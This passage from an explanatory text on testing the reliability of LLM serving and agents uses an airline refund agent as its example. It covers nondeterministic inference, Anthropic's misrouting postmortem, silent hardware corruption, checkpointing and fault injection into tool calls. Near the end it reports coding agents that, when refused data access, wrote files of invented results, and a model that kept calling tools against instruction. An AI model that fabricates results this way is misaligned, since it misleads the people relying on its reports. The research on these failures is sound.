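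Batch-invariant computation is slower because it gives up some of the shortcuts that make GPUs fast. Thinking Machines Lab's first version took 42 to 55 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Later measurements vary widely. On a single GPU, Rane measured a speed loss of about 4%, and Suzuki's run took 18% longer. Xin and colleagues, who used four GPUs and larger models, found that the built-in batch-invariant modes of SGLang and vLLM took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, averaged by type of traffic. The worst slowdowns came from runs in which the slower server could not keep up with requests, so the queue kept growing.

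Their own system, Detent, takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. They noticed that many of the fast GPU programs for adding numbers already give the same result in any batch. Results vary because the server switches between programs as the batch size changes. Detent holds constant the few values that determine which program the server chooses, but it has to be tuned for the expected traffic. With settings tuned for chat, the Qwen model took up to four times as long on lengthy documents, and the median wait for the first token rose from 0.24 to 4.75 seconds. A storm could change the airline's mix of traffic in this way.

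Another approach is to do the extra work only for requests that need a repeatable answer. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server with 11 requests in progress generated 931 tokens a second. When one of them required a repeatable answer, the built-in mode slowed the whole batch to 415 tokens a second. Their alternative generates all text the fast way. Only for requests that need repeatable answers, it then checks short stretches of the text with a fixed order of addition and redoes the text from the first mismatch. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps the shape of the batch constant by filling empty places, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant computation.

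Repeatable answers are no more accurate on average. If the airline's agent misreads a refund rule, it will misread it in the same way every time. The batch-invariant mode is mainly useful for testing, because any difference between two otherwise identical runs must come from whatever the engineers changed.

### Anthropic's misrouted requests

Rounding changes individual answers without lowering the average, but a fault that grows with traffic can make answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how, from 5 August 2025, some requests to its model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer inputs. Those servers gave worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system spreads load across servers unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In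 the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.

Misrouting affected some users much more than others, because the system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server as the first. About 30% of users of the programming tool Claude Code in this period had at least one misrouted message. Others noticed nothing, so public complaints seemed contradictory.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was reducing quality at busy times to save computing power. The company denied this and said it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its explanation fits the details it published, and the fault was an accident. But customers would have found it hard to tell an accidental fault from a deliberate reduction in quality.

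Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases all missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final score barely changes. The evaluations were also noisy. Suppose misrouting lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, overall accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points, which no ordinary benchmark would detect. If it affects 16%, overall accuracy falls by 3.2 points, but only a test running on the live system at that hour would measure the drop. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and two other faults overlapped with this one. One of them, a compiler error, gave completely wrong results only at certain batch sizes, so a prompt could fail once and then work.

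Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished the rollout two weeks later. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the live system. Evaluations can still miss problems, however. When users complained again in 2026, Anthropic's internal tests again failed at first to reproduce the problem, which the company eventually traced to three product changes (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

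### Comparing idle with peak

The airline can look for both problems by sending the same requests at idle and at peak load and comparing the results for each request. The set should include refund questions with a known answer, bookings that need a particular tool call, and requests the agent should refuse. Engineers run the set in a test copy with a dummy payment tool, first with no other traffic and then while simulated customers keep the system near capacity. They keep every setting the same as in real use.

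The idle runs need repeating too, because answers can change even when the load doesn't. Rane restarted an unchanged server three times and compared the runs in pairs. One pair differed on 25 questions and another on 62. An automatic check that used the closest pair as its baseline rejected the third run, although nothing was wrong with it. Rane therefore recommends at least three baseline runs. Normal variation also depends on the setup. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), restarting the server changed none of one model's decisions at 16-bit precision, but up to 20 at 4-bit.

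Suppose the airline uses 1,000 questions and gets one of these results:

| Comparison | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle with idle | 9 | 8 | −0.1 points |
| Idle with peak, rounding only | 12 | 11 | −0.1 points |
| Idle with peak, with a fault | 45 | 10 | −3.5 points |

The second row looks much like the first, so load adds little to the usual variation. In the third row, far more answers got worse than better, which rounding alone is unlikely to cause. The engineers can then repeat the 45 questions with batch-invariant computation at the same load. If the answers are still wrong, the engineers should look for another cause, such as a misrouted request or a document search that timed out. The cause is much easier to find if the log records which server, model version and documents produced each answer.

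An airline that rents its model can't control the provider's load, but it can test at different hours. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications for Research* (2026) notes that usage peaks during weekday working hours, and that measures to keep delays short at those times can lower quality. The airline could run its questions on weekday afternoons and Sunday nights for several weeks, so that one bad day or a new model version doesn't determine the result. Each question should start a new conversation, because otherwise, with routing like Anthropic's, every question in a run might go to the same healthy server.

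Testers should compare safety answers individually, not only in total. If three refusals turn into compliance at peak load and three compliant answers turn into refusals, the refusal rate stays the same, but the agent has still complied with three requests it should have refused. A person should read all six answers, because nearly three-quarters of the suspected changes in Kadadekar's review were grading errors.

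## Failures of processors, memory and servers

When a server loses power, it stops responding and the monitoring system detects this within seconds. A defective processor can keep running at full speed and occasionally return a wrong number, which may end up in a customer's answer or a model's weights without any error message. Testers therefore need to check both whether a system survives losing a machine and whether anyone notices when a machine produces wrong results.

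Engineers classify hardware faults by how long they last. A *transient* fault happens once and leaves no damage, such as when cosmic radiation changes a bit in memory. An *intermittent* fault comes and goes, often with temperature or workload. A *permanent* fault, such as a damaged circuit, remains until someone replaces the part. A permanent defect can cause intermittent errors, because many damaged circuits give wrong results only for certain inputs.

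### One flipped bit

The common 32-bit format stores a number as one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits:

value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

The number 0.5 has an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping one bit gives very different results depending on its position.

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
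| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

In the last row, the exponent becomes 11111110, or 254, so the value is 2¹²⁷. The same flip turns 2 into 0, because its top exponent bit is already 1. The damage depends on the stored number as well as on which bit flips.

Language models mostly use 16-bit formats. One of them, bfloat16, also has eight exponent bits, so flipping the top one does just as much damage. Another, float16, has only five, and the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768.

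Data-centre memory usually has *error-correcting codes*, extra bits that let it correct one wrong bit in a stored word and detect two. These codes can miss three or more wrong bits, and they don't protect arithmetic, as Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao explain in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026).

### Injecting flips into language models

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) introduces a tool that flips bits in a running model. The tester chooses a layer, a bit and a moment, or lets the tool pick them at random. The tool can corrupt a stored weight to imitate a memory fault, or an intermediate result to imitate a processor fault. Random word choice is turned off, so any change in the answer comes from the flip.

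The researchers tested three open models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 tasks, with one bit flip per run. Microsoft's Phi normally answered 84.0% of one set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Flips in intermediate results lowered this to 79.4% if they happened while the model was producing its first token, which contained the answer. Later flips made no difference. Flipping the top exponent bit did by far the most damage. Doing so while the model read the prompt lowered accuracy to 62.8%, but flipping any other bit left it above 80%. Faults in the last three or four layers did more damage than faults in earlier layers, because few layers remained to dampen the error.

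Average accuracy can hide rare but severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested a small language model in 500 trials, each flipping a different random selection of three in every 10,000 weight bits. Most of the damaged models worked almost normally, but 26 (5.2%) failed catastrophically. In some of those 26, flipping a single bit was enough to reproduce the collapse. Ten trials would probably have shown no such failure.

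Random single-bit flips also imitate defective hardware poorly. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) used over three million hours of simulator time to simulate defects in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. Fewer than 40% of the resulting bit-flip events changed just one bit. Only about 1% of the wrong results were infinite or "not a number" (NaN), which software can detect most easily. Single-bit tests are therefore better for finding a model's sensitive parts than for predicting how much harm real faults will do.

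During training, a wrong value can affect every later step. Altenbernd and colleagues trained small models on one GPU and flipped bits in the matrix multiplications of a random tenth of the training steps. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Nearly all the lasting harm came from faults in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights. When a monitor detected a suspicious adjustment, recomputing the latest step limited the damage.

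Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, used a different kind of fault injection and found that faults in the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, also did lasting damage. At first, faults in the attention calculations, which determine which earlier words the model attends to, barely changed the *training loss*, the model's error on its training text, but they caused the largest deviation by the end. Faults elsewhere in the forward pass caused bigger jumps that faded. The researchers' protection system therefore does the attention calculations twice and compares the results. For the backward pass, it multiplies the numbers by a power of two so that a flip is more likely to shrink them than enlarge them. The system slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

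### Silent data corruption

*Silent data corruption* occurs when hardware produces a wrong value without any error signal. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, using 15 servers that a cloud company had withdrawn because of such errors. They trained the same models on these servers and on healthy ones. When they trained a model from scratch, the training loss was nearly identical on both, but the weights gradually diverged.

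The researchers also trained an existing model further on several question-answering tasks. Most of the models were about as accurate as those from healthy servers, and their answers differed no more than they would after a change of random seed. But one server produced a model with 0% accuracy on one task, compared with 91% on a healthy server. The loss had jumped near the end of training, too late for the model to recover. The same server produced normal models for two other tasks, so one successful training run is weak evidence that a server is healthy. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, another study of faulty hardware, found that the harm was closely related to how stable the training was.

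A defective GPU used for serving can give wrong results to any customer whose request it handles. Meta (2025) warns that corrupted outputs can also bypass privacy and integrity policies. As with Anthropic's misrouted requests, the overall score may barely change while some customers get many bad answers, so the airline should send its test questions to each server separately. Servers with identical hardware and batch-invariant computation should produce exactly the same numbers, and a difference is good reason to test the hardware.

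Operators have published several rates, but they count different things:

| Operator | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| Meta, across its devices | About one fault per 1,000 devices |
| Google, training Gemini | One event every one to two weeks |
| Meta, training Llama 3 | 6 interruptions in 54 days |
| ByteDance, training language models | 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours |

The ByteDance figure comes from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which is similar to Google's estimate. Only 3 of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure. The rate fell as the company removed faulty GPUs, with 13 incidents in the first half of the period and 5 in the second.

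### Searching for defective chips

Companies can test a machine thoroughly during maintenance or run very short tests alongside its normal work. Meta (2022) reported that the short tests found 70% of corruptions within 15 days, while maintenance tests could take about six months to find the same ones. But only maintenance tests could find the other 30%, so Meta used both. It later added a method that needs no tests and looks for processor cores on which programs keep failing in unusual ways.

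Standard tests work less well for GPUs used in training. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that synthetic tests missed over 60% of them. Some GPUs failed only on certain operations or ranges of values. When the researchers replayed the workload that had exposed the fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared after about a year, so a GPU that passes its acceptance test still needs checking later. Repeated tests can also miss faults. Lei and colleagues describe a GPU that passed every offline test after a restart, then failed again a month later.

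These errors can look like software bugs. In one case, a corrupted value made a program stop with a message about mismatched data sizes, although the code at that point was correct. In another, engineers repeated a training run ten times from the same saved state. The loss jumped in at least six of the runs, but at different steps, whereas a software bug would usually appear at the same step each time.

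Zheng and colleagues' system diagnoses such cases by rerunning the actual training workload. It gives two groups of GPUs the same data, fixes the order of every addition, and compares compact fingerprints of their results to narrow down the source of the fault. ByteDance used it to handle 40 incidents, and training could resume within an hour of isolating the faulty part.

Lei and colleagues instead check results while training runs. Their system compares the results of calculations that the training software already performs twice and adds checksums to others. These checks slowed training by 0.86%. The system detected all eight machines known to be faulty, while the manufacturer's tests detected two. The comparison favours the new system, since these machines had already passed offline screening. One of them had a memory fault in which the error-correcting code missed a single flipped bit.

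### Killing a server during training

In a large training run, thousands of GPUs exchange results at every step, so losing one server normally stops them all. To resume, engineers load a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights and everything else needed to continue, including the position in the training data.

A tester can rehearse this by cutting the power to one server between two checkpoints. She measures how long it takes to detect the loss, replace the server, load the checkpoint and repeat the lost steps. She then compares the resumed run with an undisturbed run from the same checkpoint. If the computation is repeatable, the two should match exactly, and any difference may mean that the software skipped or repeated some training data. In a second test, she cuts the power while the software is saving a checkpoint, to see whether it later loads the half-written checkpoint as if it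 were complete.

Saving often takes time, but saving rarely means repeating more work after a failure. If a save takes δ, the interval between saves is T, and the average time between failures is M, the share of time lost is roughly

δ/T + T/(2M)

The second term assumes that a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when

T = √(2δM)

Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024 used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Hardware caused 78% of them. The average time between interruptions was 54 × 24 / 419 ≈ 3.1 hours, or 186 minutes. If a save took one minute, the best interval between saves would be √(2 × 1 × 186) ≈ 19 minutes. Saving would then take about 5% of the time, and repeating lost work another 5%. If a save took five seconds, the best interval would be under six minutes and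 the total loss about 3%. Detecting each failure and restarting would add another 5% if it took ten minutes per failure.

The halfway assumption fits one smaller run fairly well. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training on 504 GPUs with 56.2 hours between failures and, in one phase, a checkpoint every 2.2 hours. The 23 interrupted runs lost an average of 0.98 hours of work, close to half the interval. Individual losses ranged from a few minutes to about three hours, partly because staff sometimes stopped a run just after a save.

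The formula no longer holds when failures are very frequent or come in bursts. *PHOENIX* (2026) cites figures for clusters of around 100,000 GPUs: one failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute stall after each, and a checkpoint about every 33 minutes. If failures are independent, only about one in six attempts to reach the next checkpoint would succeed.

A run of that size needs a way to continue without the failed part. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a system that divides the GPUs into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When the researchers killed one group in a test with about 98,000 GPUs, the system took about three minutes to handle the failure and redo the failed step, then continued with 11 groups. They calculated that the system would raise productive time from 44% to 80%. The 44% doesn't subtract time spent repeating work since the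 last checkpoint, so the real advantage could be larger.

A more recent run shows how much can depend on the supporting software and equipment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers 21.9 days of training on 6,144 GPUs. Steps that contributed to the final model took up 77.0% of that time. (The report calls this share goodput, a term that means something different for servers.) Excluding the 1.7 days the cluster spent on other work, the share would be about 83%. Before the last fifth of the steps, engineers restarted the run with all their accumulated infrastructure fixes, and the share rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. The improved period lasted only 3.4 days, so some of the gain may have been luck.

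### Killing a replica in mid-answer

A *replica* is a complete running copy of the model, often spread over several GPUs. Because these GPUs work together on every token, one failed GPU can stop the whole replica. *FailSafe* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that redistributes the work when GPUs fail. It kept an eight-GPU server performing well with up to three failed GPUs.

Suppose the airline has four replicas and a tester kills one while it is answering 50 customers. The model's weights are safe on disk, but the KV caches for those 50 conversations are lost. Another replica has to process each conversation again, including any part of the answer the customer has already seen, and continue from there. If it restarts the answer, the new version may contradict what the customer has already seen. The test should also include conversations in which the agent has just called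 the payment tool, since repeating that call could send a second refund.

Researchers disagree about whether losing the cache or losing capacity matters more. *GhostServe* (2026) focuses on the cache, which can exceed 300 GB for long inputs and takes a lot of computing to rebuild. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) describes a system that copies the cache in the background so that conversations can continue elsewhere, with negligible slowdown in normal use. But *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) argues that the main loss is capacity that is ready to use, because GPUs produce nothing while a replica restarts. It proposes keeping data such as the weights in GPU memory after the serving program crashes, so that a new copy of the program can use them. For the airline, faster restarts would help more with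 short baggage questions, which are quick to process again, while copying the cache would help more with long rebooking conversations.

The surviving replicas must also have room for the extra work. Suppose each of the four can handle 10 requests a second and together they receive 28. Killing one raises the load from 70% to 93% of capacity. The simple queueing formula predicts that the mean response time then rises from 0.33 to 1.5 seconds, even before counting the interrupted conversations. At 32 requests a second, the three survivors would be overloaded. In general, n replicas can lose one without overload only if their load is below (n − 1)/n of capacity, so two replicas must each stay below half.

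*LUMEN* (2026) describes a recovery system that accounts for how busy each surviving replica is when it reassigns conversations. This reduces delays but can't replace missing capacity. The airline should run the test at its normal busy-hour load and measure the delay for all customers, including those whose replica didn't fail.

### Copies that fail together

Suppose each replica is down 1% of the time and any one of them can serve all the customers. If failures are independent, two replicas are down together 0.01% of the time and three only 0.0001%. But some faults affect every copy. If p is the share of time each copy is down and β is the part of that downtime with a shared cause, then n copies are all down for about

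βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The table uses p = 1% and compares no shared causes with β = 5%.

| Copies | Yearly downtime, independent failures | Yearly downtime, 5% from shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 5.2 hours |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 4.4 hours |

When the copies can fail from a shared cause, the third copy saves less than an hour a year, and a fourth would save almost nothing. Removing the shared cause would save much more time.

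Power and cooling faults are a common cause of simultaneous failures, since servers in the same rack usually depend on the same equipment. In one of Beam's training runs, a single fault took down several racks at once. Copies can also share a software bug. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* quotes a 2015 warning from the US Federal Aviation Administration about the Boeing 787. If its four main generator control units were powered up together, all four would switch to a failsafe mode after 248 days of continuous power, and the aircraft would lose all AC electrical power. Having four units gave no protection because all four had the same bug, and a week-long soak test would have been too short to reveal it.

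Copies of a model also share its mistakes. Suppose three agents vote on each refund and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only 0.7% of the time. But if all three run the same model with the same prompt and misread the same rule, the majority may be wrong almost 5% of the time.

Repeating a calculation does not always reveal a fault. Huang and colleagues tested a safeguard that produces the first token of an answer twice and compares the results. It added 3.4% to the time to first token and caught 82% of the faults that lowered accuracy. Most of those it missed had corrupted the KV cache. Both calculations read the same damaged cache, so both could produce the same wrong token.

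A tool like Chaos Monkey that shuts down one random server at a time won't reveal these weaknesses. The tester should list everything the copies share, such as a power supply, a network switch, a settings file or a model provider, and disable each in turn in a test copy of the system. The tester can't disable unknown software bugs this way, but the airline can update and restart its servers on different days. A bug that appears after a fixed running time would then stop them one by one, leaving engineers time to react.

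## Failures of tools, model calls and messages in agents

A failed server usually appears to an agent as a tool that returns an error or doesn't answer. The agent then has to retry, use another tool, ask someone or stop, and a bad choice can do more harm than the fault itself. For example, if an airline's agent sends a refund twice because the payment tool is slow, the airline has still lost money after every machine recovers. Testers therefore inject a fault where the agent would encounter it and record what the agent does next.

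### Where to inject a fault

A tester can inject a fault into a model's reply, a tool call, or a message between agents. Testers usually use a *proxy*, a program that sits between the agent and the model, tool or other agent it communicates with. The proxy passes most traffic on unchanged and alters selected replies, without any change to the agent's own code.

| Kind of fault | Example in the booking tool | What the agent can notice |
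|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | The tool replies that it is temporarily unavailable | The call failed |
| Delay | The reply takes 30 seconds | Nothing, unless its software stops waiting |
| No reply | The tool never answers | The call may or may not have taken effect |
| Malformed reply | The price field contains a word instead of a number | The format is wrong, if something checks it |
| Plausible wrong value | The tool returns a fare of €210 instead of €120 | Nothing |

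Agents handle visible faults much better than invisible ones. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations, mostly on small or older models, with ten runs for each type of fault. On average they passed 8.6 to 10 of the ten runs when a tool failed to execute, but only 4.2 to 5.2 when it returned bad data.

The tester also has to choose how long the fault lasts. Like hardware faults, tool faults can be transient, intermittent or permanent. If a fault hits 30% of calls at random, an agent that tries up to three times succeeds about 97% of the time. If the fault is permanent, retrying doesn't help, and the agent should find another way or report the problem. So a test that uses only transient faults will favour agents that always retry.

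Small fault rates add up over a conversation, as they do for missing fields. If each tool call independently fails 5% of the time, a rebooking that needs eight calls has a 34% chance of at least one failure.

A small delay can also lengthen a run by much more than the delay itself. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed a single model call by one second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software. The run took 48 seconds longer on average. When they delayed one message between agents by a second, it took 59 seconds longer on average. The median increases were much lower, at about 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for most of the average increase. ChatDev's runs also vary in length without any fault, so the delay may not have caused all of the extra time.

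### A fault mix from public bug reports

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) based their mix of faults on bug reports, whereas testers often choose one by guesswork. The team collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public projects that connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. A language model then sorted the discussions by the type and duration of the failure. About three-quarters described no failure, and the mix is based on the 13,824 failures with a clear type and duration. Of these, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed replies, and 10% were delays or missing replies. Most of the failures (91%) were permanent.

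Their proxy, MCP-Injector, draws faults from this mix. The researchers gave 25 tasks to two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B (about 20 and 120 billion parameters). Each model ran in three agent frameworks, which are software that plans the steps and handles the tool calls. The researchers ran each combination of task, model and framework three times without the proxy, three times with the proxy changing nothing, and three times with it injecting faults, for 1,350 runs in all. The proxy made no measurable difference when it changed nothing, so the proxy itself didn't cause the losses.

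Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, a fall of 60%. The agents still finished between 88% and 97% of their runs, depending on the model and framework. Among runs that finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%. A dashboard that counted finished runs would therefore have greatly understated how much worse the answers had become.

The loss depended heavily on the task. It was 97% on a task that needed live data about video games, but only 19% on a unit conversion task, where the model could do the arithmetic itself. In one conversion run, the agent ignored its tools, worked from memory, and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the request. A grader who looked only at the answer might likewise give full marks to a refund rule the airline's agent had quoted from memory. The agent gave a plausible answer without using its tools properly in 6% of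 the runs with faults and almost 5% of the runs without them, so faults were not the main cause.

The larger model was no better at tolerating faults. Both models lost about the same share of their score. With faults, the 120B model finished 91.1% of its runs, compared with 95.6% for the 20B model, but that gap may be due to chance, and about half of it was also present without faults. The results are too uncertain to rule out a modest advantage for either model.

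The choice of framework may matter more. Agents built with LangChain lost less than those built with the other two frameworks, but the evidence is weak. The framework that lost most made many more tool calls and received 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain, so the extra faults may explain part of its larger loss.

These results cover only two models from one family, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, so they can't show that better models in general handle faults no better. The mix of faults is also deliberately harsh, because people are more likely to report a fault that persists than one that disappears when they try again. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no information about those. When a tool that a task needs never works, even a perfect agent can't complete the task, so some of the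 60% loss was unavoidable. For the airline, a better measure under permanent faults would be how often the agent says that it couldn't finish.

### Repeated runs and self-correction

One successful run doesn't show that an agent is reliable. If it completes a refund correctly 90% of the time and the runs are independent, it will get ten refunds in a row right only 35% of the time. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, combines repetition with two other kinds of stress in one measure:

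R(k, ε, λ)

This is the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all k runs when the tester rewords the request to degree ε and injects tool faults at intensity λ. When ε and λ are zero and k is 1, it is the ordinary success rate. Success depends on the final state of the database, such as whether the right passenger has a confirmed booking, so the agent may reach that state through any sequence of actions.

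Gupta tested two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The models ran in two agent designs. *ReAct* alternates between reasoning and acting. *Reflexion* adds a step in which the agent reviews its own failures and revises its approach. Gupta ran each combination twice.

With Gemini, the simpler design, ReAct, recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), while Reflexion recovered from 35 of 52 (67%) despite making more extra tool calls per fault. Gupta suggests that reflection complicates a decision for which a plain retry is often enough. However, if the two designs were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in eight.

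In a separate comparison of fault types, agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts and 93.75% of runs with rate limits, where a tool refuses requests because it has received too many. Agents tended to abandon the task after a rate limit when they should have waited and retried. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is four failed runs. The three-part measure is more useful than these results, and the airline could apply it to its own agent with a larger k.

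### Truncated and empty model replies

Calls to the model can fail, just as calls to tools can. AgentChaos, a tool that Tan, Sun and colleagues released in 2026, intercepts the replies that a model provider sends to an agent. It can replace a reply with an error or a timeout, empty it, cut it to 30% of its length, garble its characters, or put it in the wrong format. The fault can affect one call, every call, a random 30% of calls, or the first three calls. The researchers tested five agent systems with four models.

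The most severe faults were not the most harmful. A server error is obvious, and most software retries it. A truncated or empty reply can pass as a normal one, so the next step uses it, and truncation lowered success the most. It was also the hardest fault to diagnose afterwards, with existing methods identifying it correctly only 4.3% of the time. Engineers who read the logs tend to blame the model for a poor answer. (*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduces 275 recorded runs, some with known faults and some without, on which teams can test their diagnostic tools.)

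The effect of faults depended heavily on how the system divided the work. MapCoder passes each programming problem through a planner, a coder and a debugger in turn, so a single early fault can spoil all the later work. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, its success rate on one set of problems fell by an average of 49 percentage points across the faults, compared with 18 to 24 points for three systems in which agents discuss or revise their work.

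The project's website, AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, says these systems rank the same with all four models, and concludes that design determines robustness and the model does not. The figures on the same page support this only for MapCoder, which did worst with every model. The other three systems changed places. Of those three, the debate system MAD lost the most with Claude and the least with GPT-5.2.

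Real agent software handles empty replies inconsistently. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examines bug reports from several agent projects. Of 12 reports about empty replies, four described crashes and three described silent errors. One tool, Gemini-CLI, dropped the user's latest message and carried on. If the airline's agent did this, a customer might write "no, cancel that" and the agent would go ahead with the booking.

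A program can catch many of these faults with simple checks. Providers usually send a code with each reply that shows why the model stopped, so the airline's software can reject a reply that ended because it reached a length limit. A broken connection may leave no code, so the software should also treat a missing code as an error.

### Lost and incomplete messages between agents

Some systems divide the work among several agents. At the airline, one agent might plan the steps, a second look up the booking and the refund rule, a third check those findings, and a fourth make the decision. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when messages between such agents are late, lost, outdated, incomplete or wrong. The study used 100 tasks, three models and three arrangements of agents, in more than 29,000 runs. In the main experiment, 15,882 faults reached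 their target, and 80.2% of the runs with these faults failed. Some of these tasks would have failed even without a fault.

With faults, a simple chain succeeded in 3.3% of runs, and an arrangement in which a supervisor delegated the work and made the decision succeeded in 3.2%. The third arrangement, called Flat, succeeded in 53.0%. It was a chain with a second route that carried the worker's findings directly to the deciding agent.

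Nearly all of this advantage came from faults that lost the message containing the findings. In those cases, Flat's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than the chain's, because the researchers had left the second route undamaged. When the fault hit an earlier message, before the routes divided, the difference was less than one point because the fault affected both routes.

Agents could also recover by fetching the information again. In one comparison on website administration tasks, researchers dropped a message that carried a tool's result back to the agents. The agents later received another result of the same kind in 82 of 110 runs, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs in which they received no such result all failed.

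Changing the model helped much less than adding the second route. In matched runs, a different model rescued 0.2% to 4.5% of the failures, while the Flat arrangement rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% for incomplete messages and zero for findings that never arrived, since a missing message usually stops the work. In one case, the checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the researchers counted the run as a failure because the evidence didn't support the answer. This strict standard would suit an airline that has to justify its refund decisions, but it makes the failure rates hard to compare with ordinary accuracy because they include some correct answers.

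The second route increased the share of failures that were silent, mainly by reducing the number of visible failures. Silent failures were 19% of all failures in the chain and 52% in the Flat arrangement.

The researchers also tested two protections on 106 failures. Resending lost messages and ignoring duplicates rescued 68% of them. Checking each message for the required evidence, and fetching it again if it was missing or inconsistent, rescued the other 32%. Neither method could replace the other. When the fault also corrupted every route the evidence could take, the two methods together rescued none of 18 runs.

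### How the error reaches the model

An agent that receives an error should repeat the call if a brief outage caused the failure, correct the call if it contained an invalid date, and stop if it lacks permission. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found that a model's choice among these responses depends partly on where in the conversation the error appears. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, with random word choice turned off so that any difference came from the change in the conversation.

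Normally the error appears in the tool's reply and the model has to interpret it. With errors presented this way, five of the six models in the first experiment retried the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. Most models chose a better next step when the tool's reply included one sentence of guidance, such as a statement that the failure was temporary. Moving the error into a separate note also helped most models.

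Removing the failed call from the conversation when adding the note made Llama-3.3-70B keep going when it should have stopped. After an error that no retry could fix, the model correctly stopped 95% of the time with the normal form. It stopped only 2% of the time when the researchers deleted the failed call and added the note to the user's earlier request. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. A smaller Llama model kept calling tools in all 60 cases, even when the note included an instruction not to call any tool again.

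In the constructed test cases, two Llama models accounted for most of the difference between keeping the failed call and deleting it. Without those models, keeping the call was no better on average.

Woo and colleagues then built the better form into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with faulty tools, the change raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on Loud/Quiet, a benchmark with longer tasks. The software has to infer the type of error from its wording, and on ToolMaze it gave the right guidance for only 30% of explicit errors. A version that was given the type of each fault scored 17 to 19 points higher still. The airline's own tools have access to the reason they failed, so their error messages should include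 whether the error is temporary.

In the clearest example, a coding agent's data service refused it access. With the normal form, two Qwen models wrote a file of invented results in 33% and 50% of runs. With the new form, they reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The sample is small, and the study didn't include the strongest commercial models, which may need less help.

The guidance for temporary errors encourages the model to repeat the call, which can be dangerous. Woo and colleagues warn against using this guidance for payments and other actions with side effects unless something prevents duplicates.

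### When the confirmation is lost

Suppose the airline's agent requests a €120 refund from the payment tool and gets no reply for 30 seconds. The request may never have reached the tool. The tool may have paid the customer, but its confirmation was lost. Or the request may still be in a queue and take effect two minutes later. The agent gets the same timeout in all three cases. If it tries again, the customer may get €240, and if it doesn't, she may get nothing.

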